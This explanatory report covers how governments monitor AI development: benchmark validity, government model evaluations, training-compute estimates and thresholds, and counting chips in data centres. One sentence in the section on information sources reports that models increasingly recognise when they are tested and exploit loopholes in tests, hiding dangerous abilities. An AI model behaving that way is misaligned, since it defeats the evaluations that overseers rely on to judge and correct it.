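# Technical monitoring of AI development for governments

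## Measuring and monitoring: the basic ideas

Technical monitoring of AI development means regularly collecting figures for governments on how much computing power exists and where, how much of it goes into training the largest models, what those models can do, who uses them and what harm they cause. Governments have long kept similar figures on prices, traffic and disease, but the practice is new for AI. Research institutes and AI companies still produce most of the numbers, and governments set up their first AI testing bodies only in 2023.

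A minister weighing export controls on chips might ask how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one. In the spring of 2026, there were two answers. According to scores published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests on the same model and put the gap at about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

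Both numbers are inferred rather than directly observed. To get one, somebody has to choose which models to compare, pick a set of tasks, run every model on them under similar conditions, put the scores on one scale, and find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's current level. Any of these steps can change the result, and in this case the choice of tasks changed it a lot. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test, so the two sides agreed on that test at least, but they disagreed about which other tests to include.

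The minister also has to say what "behind" means. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched another Chinese model, released in June 2026, to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber skills, such as breaking into software. The Chinese model is therefore roughly six months behind if the minister is concerned about the economy, or four if the concern is hackers.

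### Measurement and monitoring

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic, gave the subject its two main terms in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They define measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something, which doesn't require an exact number. If officials could only have guessed a quantity to within a factor of ten, an estimate good to within a factor of two counts as a measurement. However, someone must state beforehand what the uncertainty is about.

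Monitoring is measurement repeated over time so that officials notice changes. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on technology and society, adds that the repeated measurements should come in a common format. Otherwise, the findings do not form a series that officials can compare over time.

Governments have usually learned about AI by convening experts. Whittlestone and Clark consider this "too ad-hoc and slow", though they concede that a convened group can be the best source when very little is known or when a field has just changed several times in quick succession. They argue that officials often need regular measurements to know when to convene such a group. Inflation is the usual comparison. Statisticians collect thousands of prices by a fixed method, so experts can debate what the latest change means and what to do about it without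 first meeting to establish whether prices rose.

A one-off study can still have effects. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they performed better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. But an audit describes only the version tested, and companies keep changing their products. Enforcing a limit on bias therefore requires repeated audits.

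Expert advice can also be published regularly, and the main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which is guided by more than 100 experts and has appeared yearly since January 2025, with shorter updates in between. Its second key update (2025) put open-weight models, which anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Regular assessment shortens the wait, but the report is still some way from a statistical series because its scope can change between editions. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects,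 which the 2025 edition had covered. An expert panel may have good reasons for such a change, but anyone following one of those subjects from year to year can no longer do so through the report.

CAISI's evaluations are closer to a series. Before the two already described, it tested earlier DeepSeek models and, in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Later evaluations plot Chinese and American models over time on a common scale. The benchmarks still vary slightly between evaluations. The evaluation of V4 Pro used benchmarks from five fields, while the results table for GLM-5.2 covers four and no longer includes abstract reasoning.

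### The basic vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. During training, the program processes enormous amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. One such process from start to finish is called a training run.

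Training takes specialised chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which handle many calculations at once and were originally designed for computer graphics. Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit. "Compute" can mean the capacity of such chips or the amount of calculation done on them, and the meaning is usually clear from context. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean the chips together with the software and data centres around them.

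The unit for the amount of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP per second is a measure of speed, and people who write about AI policy often confuse the two. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a law blog. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. One H100 would therefore need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips never sustain their peak in a real training run.

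A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which different models can be scored. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid programming interface (API). (Open-source is a stricter term that also covers the code, training data and licence, though people disagree about how much of each it requires.) The difference between open-weight and closed models matters for monitoring. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without needing anyone's permission, but it went through cloud services to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Use is harder to measure for open-weight models, because nobody can count all the people running copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can count its users.

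### Validity, error and coverage

Official statisticians have worked on the quality of figures for decades. The OECD (2011), an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines quality as fitness for use and divides it into seven dimensions, including relevance, accuracy, timeliness and coherence. The UN Statistics Division (2025) reports that national statistical offices agree there is no single measure of quality. For figures about AI, three questions matter most: whether the figure measures what policymakers care about, how far off it could be, and what it leaves out. The OECD treats the last of these, coverage, as part of relevance and accuracy, but it deserves separate attention for AI because so much of the important activity happens inside companies and security services.

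Validity is the hardest of the three to judge. A minister wants to know whether a model can do mathematics, not just how it scored on one test. In the example given in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that ability determines whether the model can price insurance or file a tax return. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologists' term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability behind it. A score can be poor evidence of ability for mundane reasons. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from a school competition that bans calculators. The numbers in these questions are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

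Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, but the weakness is so widespread that the imprecision matters little. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often correlated only weakly.

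A case from July 2026 shows how this could mislead a government. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. That same month, the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by UK AISI and CAISI found the model significantly below the most recent leading models at cyber tasks. Both results can be correct, but only the joint assessment bears on whether the model is dangerous in an attacker's hands.

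Error is easier to express in numbers, but only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. CAISI does report margins of error. It gives V4 Pro a combined score of 800, plus or minus 28, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scores 999, plus or minus 27, so we can be confident that it ranks above V4 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scores 749, plus or minus 46. Its range overlaps with V4 Pro's, so the order of those two is less certain.

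Margins like these cover statistical noise but not the effects of the test set-up. In the work on GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a custom prompt from the model's developer. The margins also leave out the effect of the choice of benchmarks, which explains much of the six-month gap between DeepSeek's answer and CAISI's.

Coverage is the share of the thing being measured that a dataset includes. A precise measurement can still have low coverage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it was supposed to test. Lists and counts have the same weakness. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) notes that US federal agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI, but that the requirement exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Even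 a flawless count of the remaining agencies' uses would miss those that outsiders most want to know about. CAISI's comparison of countries covers only publicly released models, so it misses the newest systems, which companies use internally first.

### Where the information comes from

Public evidence is the cheapest source, and includes research papers, company announcements, published scores and downloadable code. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles databases of models, chips and data centres, and uses public information to estimate how much compute went into each model. The AI Index at Stanford University gathers figures from many sources into a yearly report. The OECD compares countries' AI policies and computing resources and tracks reports of harm from AI systems.

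Atkinson and O'Bryan show that outsiders can study governments' use of AI with few resources. They ran Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021. By 2026, the average flagged share of a document was 7% in the Chinese sources (95% interval 2 to 12%) and 5% in the American ones (1 to 11%). The ranges overlap too much to say which government uses AI more. The measure's validity is also doubtful, because a flagged press release is evidence of how an office drafts its text but not much evidence of how senior officials make decisions. Coverage is thin, with only five documents from the White House science office for 2026, and the company behind Pangram helped pay for the study. Still, anybody could repeat the analysis on the same sources every month, and researchers could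 use sudden jumps to decide where to look more closely.

Outsiders can only estimate what AI companies do not publish about their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

A government can also run its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. In the United States, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, does similar work and, according to NIST, also assesses the adoption of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. The centre now appears online as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its evaluations up to July 2026 use the older name. Access to closed models depends on voluntary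 agreements with developers. NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed under these agreements, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. It also reports that some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

Government testers can keep their questions secret, which stops developers from training on them. But outsiders then cannot repeat the work, which is awkward when the tester belongs to one of the countries being compared. CAISI partly addresses this concern by fixing its list of benchmarks before it sees the results. All testers also face a newer problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

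The remaining source is disclosure by the developers. When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses what to show. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but nothing on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had to test all three itself. Governments could remove that choice by making disclosure compulsory, but Whittlestone and Clark did not want this in 2021. Apart from confidential exchanges about security threats, they wanted governments to look only at what an ordinary customer could see. Later authors ask for much more. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2023 that the British government ask leading companies to tell it when they begin large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for, at minimum, mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for employees who speak out.

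The case for compulsory reporting is strongest where the other two sources provide the least information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers whether AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up drastically. An early sign would be the share of research contributions that come from AI systems, but much of the data on that exists only inside the companies. The paper therefore recommends that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. A legal duty to report does not guarantee good data, though. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a federal audit that found the compulsory agency inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

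## Compute used to train a model

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Regulators like this measure because developers plan it in advance and can calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators set this threshold in 2023 with that year's technology in mind. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess the model's risks. In the United States, the Biden administration's January 2025 export-control framework used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

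The companies with the largest models rarely publish how much compute they used to train them, so forecasters and policy researchers mostly use Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch's database had grown to more than 3,700 models by November 2026.

### Three ways to estimate it

When a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure in its database. For other models, *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods of estimating training compute.

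The first is to count the operations. During training, a network processes each piece of data forwards, to produce an output, and then backwards, to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four, which makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

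An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula in an annex. In one of the worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

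The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer, OpenAI, wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation:

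2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days and the type of chip. Epoch assumed the utilisation and the number format, choosing the format a large company would likely have used in 2020. With 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because that method does not need a guess about utilisation.

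The third method estimates training compute from benchmark scores, and is used when a developer has published too little for the other two methods. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute. It uses each curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. A regulator relying on this method would have wrongly placed both models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

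Researchers also cannot use these estimates to study whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume that it does. Epoch does not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra calculation before they answer and so score higher than expected from their training compute alone.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch gives each record one of three confidence labels, each defined by a 90% interval. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label indicates.

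GPT-4 is in the Speculative class. Epoch's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip peaks at about 300 trillion FLOP per second and utilisation was between 30 and 50%, the total is between 1.7 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a much narrower range. The main uncertainty is whether these second-hand reports are correct, because OpenAI has never confirmed the number of chips or the duration.

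Errors of this size matter most near a legal threshold. Suppose Epoch estimates that a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the European threshold, and the record is in the Likely class. Assume that the error is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The 90% range for this class, a factor of 10 in either direction, extends one unit on each side of the estimate on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, the standard deviation is 1/1.645, or 0.61. The threshold is twice the estimate, which is 0.30 units higher, or about half a standard deviation. The chance that the model is over the threshold is therefore about 31%.

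| Class | 90% interval | Chance that a model estimated at 5 × 10^24 is really above 10^25 | Estimate at which that chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 15% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | within 10 times | 31% | 1 × 10^24 |
| Speculative | within about 31 times | 37% | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The true chances are probably a little lower, because the calculation ignores that small models are more common than large ones. Even so, a Likely estimate between 10^24 and 10^26 leaves real doubt about whether a model is above the threshold.

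Developers can estimate training compute much more accurately from their own records. The European Commission asks them for an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and for a figure with two significant digits in the notification. With that margin, it is uncertain whether a model exceeds the 10^25 threshold only once the estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

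### Hard cases

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Several common techniques make this compute harder to count.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network are divided into sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which run for each token. Epoch counts only the active experts. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, using the total in the formula gives an answer fifteen times too high. This error is easy to avoid when the developer publishes both numbers. It is one reason the Commission offers the short formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

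Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on specialised data. Anyone with enough chips can fine-tune an open-weight model, which raises the question of whose compute counts. Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and it does not count variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as additional models in its tally of large models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model is already in the systemic-risk class and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the initial training compute, so very few companies will reach a third. The Commission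 accepts this and describes its criterion as mainly forward-looking.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software grades the attempts, and training favours whatever worked. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which takes only forward passes. Writing takes 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, so if a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains once on the best ten, the writing comes to 200 units and the training to 60. Applying the usual formula to the ten chosen answers would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. The Commission uses the same numbers in its example for synthetic data (training material generated by a model), and it wants all 100 samples counted unless the data are publicly accessible.

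The hardware method is not much help for reinforcement learning, because utilisation during that stage is low and poorly known. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for the initial training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix.

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. When counting a distilled model's training compute, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent model. This is practical, since a developer often cannot know another company's figure, but it means a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from its own training compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude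 models.

A developer can also improve results after training by using more compute each time the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold rules and finds none that imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go may need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute while answering. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative and has not been measured, but it is well established that more compute during answering can reduce the training compute needed.

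Finally, the figure leaves out most of the research behind a model. The Commission excludes experiments that help only through what people learn from them. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. Their shares of FLOP are probably higher because experiments use chips less efficiently. Even so, a government that counted only the final run would underestimate the cost of building a leading model from scratch.

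### Does training compute still track capability?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper uses a regression to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among training compute, release date, developer and an unexplained remainder. Training compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models, but the paper attributes 80 to 90% of the performance of the best-scoring (frontier) models to it.

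Below the frontier, technique matters a great deal. After allowing for date and developer, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match models at the 90th percentile. The compute that large developers needed to reach one fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 over the period.

Mertens and colleagues base their frontier result on a comparison between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and report that the compute of the top models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which implies about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, but Epoch estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only 76 times as much. Epoch's estimate is imprecise, but if it is closer to the truth, compute accounts for much less of the improvement than the study found.

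*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that developers reach with a given amount of initial training compute, after all further training. This upper limit rises steadily with compute, but among models that have had only the initial training, larger ones quite often score below smaller ones. Compute therefore seems to be a better guide to what a developer could achieve than to how good a particular model is.

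The upper limit on the capability that a given amount of compute can produce also rises as methods improve. Existing estimates put this progress at a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would therefore take about 1.7 × 10^24 in 2026 at the slowest rate and 7 × 10^22 at the fastest. As a result, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

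A training compute threshold seems reasonable if it only decides which models get a closer look. European law uses its threshold roughly this way. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission can designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Training compute is much less suitable for ranking models or for deciding that a small one is safe.

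### What developers disclose, and how many models are above the line

In November 2026, Epoch AI's public list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries. The newest entry dated from mid-2025, so the real total must be higher by now. Epoch had also found 22 models that it believed were below this threshold, but it could not rule out that they had reached it.

Epoch labels the estimates on its list by precision, and only nine of the 33 have the best label. None of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although the three companies account for 19 of the entries. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure and infers from their quality and the developers' resources that they belong on the list. Epoch describes only one total, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer.

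Epoch observed in May 2025 that leading developers had been publishing fewer training details in recent years. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades each company on such disclosure. In March 2026, Denain and Wu wrote that the best source on compute spending so far had been the documents companies file before going public, as MiniMax and Z.ai did in January. Those filings report how much money was spent on research compute, but outsiders still have to estimate the FLOP used to train each model.

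Legal duties to publish have had mixed results too. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. If detailed enough, these could help outsiders with the first estimation method. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

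The Commission should know more than the public, because developers have had to notify it of models above the threshold since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that break the rules. It must protect trade secrets, so it may now hold good unpublished figures for models whose training compute Epoch can only guess at.

### Projections

How many models will a regulator have to deal with? Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this in April 2025. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their median case. They gave 30 to 40% of it to training models for release and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. After a thousand simulations with varied assumptions, they had medians and 90% intervals for the cumulative number of models:

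| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch's own projection, from May 2025, was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The database includes only models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. The largest models nearly always qualify when they come out, but smaller ones often do not. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. As the largest models grow, 10^25 FLOP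 will become an ordinary size, and the projections for that threshold will increasingly be too low. On the other hand, some of the models will fall outside European law, for instance because they are released only in China.

So far, the available counts are consistent with the forecast. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24. By mid-2025, Epoch's list had 33, already above the lower end of the forecast interval for the end of that year. Adding all 22 doubtful cases would make 55, which is still within the interval. Kumar and Manning also report that their intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted their forecasting model to those years.

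There is no complete public count for 2026 to compare with the forecast. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, which is compatible with the median forecast of 32 more during the year. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP is harder to judge, because Epoch's list has only two models with estimates above that threshold, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it stops half a year before the first date in the forecast. Very large runs may also come later than the trend suggests, because companies need their chips for other work too. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 GPUs he thought OpenAI had.

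If the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing, regulators will need more staff or a higher threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends reviewing the threshold at regular intervals. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing it. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the intervals run from 6 to 35. To apply such a rule, a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which the leading companies mostly do not disclose.

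## Chips and data centres: how much compute exists

Besides the compute spent on individual models, governments want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and who uses them. Officials need this information to set export controls and plan electricity grids. Owners rarely publish an inventory, but chips are hard to hide completely. A handful of companies sell most of them and report their revenue, and buyers put them in huge buildings that need power lines and cooling equipment.

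Epoch AI has one database of data centres and others of chip sales, owners and users. By late 2026, the data-centre database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW), according to Epoch AI. IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw at once. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. However, data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

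### From satellite images to chips

The work starts with finding the sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media as the usual leads. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's in New Albany, Ohio. If they know only a site's rough location, they search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and recognised the design from an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

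From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except for the cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation around it. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans takes commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. Data centres also normally need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit documents list the number and capacity of the generators. Owners often buy enough backup for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's power. However, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that.

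The central step is to estimate power from cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity has to roughly match the power of the equipment inside. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, an image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling for the seven, or about 30 MW each. A permit document states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

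144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

Some of that cooling removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch divides the cooling capacity by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. It then multiplies IT power by a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) to get the whole facility's power. The default ratio is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so with a ratio of 1.2, the IT power of the Omaha building is between about 175 and 210 MW.

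The number of chips follows from the IT power:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips themselves take 5.6 (8 × 700 W), so the overhead is 1.82. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, accounts for the remaining computing equipment in the building. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s:

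100,000,000 W ÷ (700 W × 1.82 × 1.14) ≈ 69,000

Epoch's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For this site, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or about 49,000 to 96,000 chips.

This range takes for granted that the chips are H100s. When the owner has not disclosed the type, Epoch looks at which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. It then converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing their combined peak speed by that of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. (An H100 works about twice as fast with these as with 16-bit numbers. Data sheets often double the speed again by assuming "sparsity", a shortcut that most workloads cannot use, and Epoch removes this.)

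If the 100 MW powered Nvidia's newer B200s instead, each chip would draw 1,200 W and be worth about 2.5 H100s. With the combined overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch derives from Nvidia's GB200 system, the building would hold about 48,000 chips, equal to 120,000 H100s. Guessing the wrong type of chip can therefore distort the result more than a typical error in the power estimate.

Even the ranking of the largest sites depends on whether one counts power or compute. The last column here divides Epoch AI's compute figure by its power figure:

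| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in compute because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, which have a lower peak speed per watt. Chips also improve from year to year, so compute grows faster than power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. An energy ministry tracking power would therefore measure slower growth than an export-control office tracking compute.

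### How far to trust the estimates

The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a site's true cooling capacity. For other sites, Epoch could only compare the predictions with other estimates, such as one based on a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. This is encouraging, but the errors were larger at first and Epoch tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so predictions for new sites may be less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it.

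The biggest published mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, where Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat per fan. The resulting estimate was 1.5 GW, and the researchers noticed the error only because this was implausible for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but for now an owner could use similar features to help hide a large cluster.

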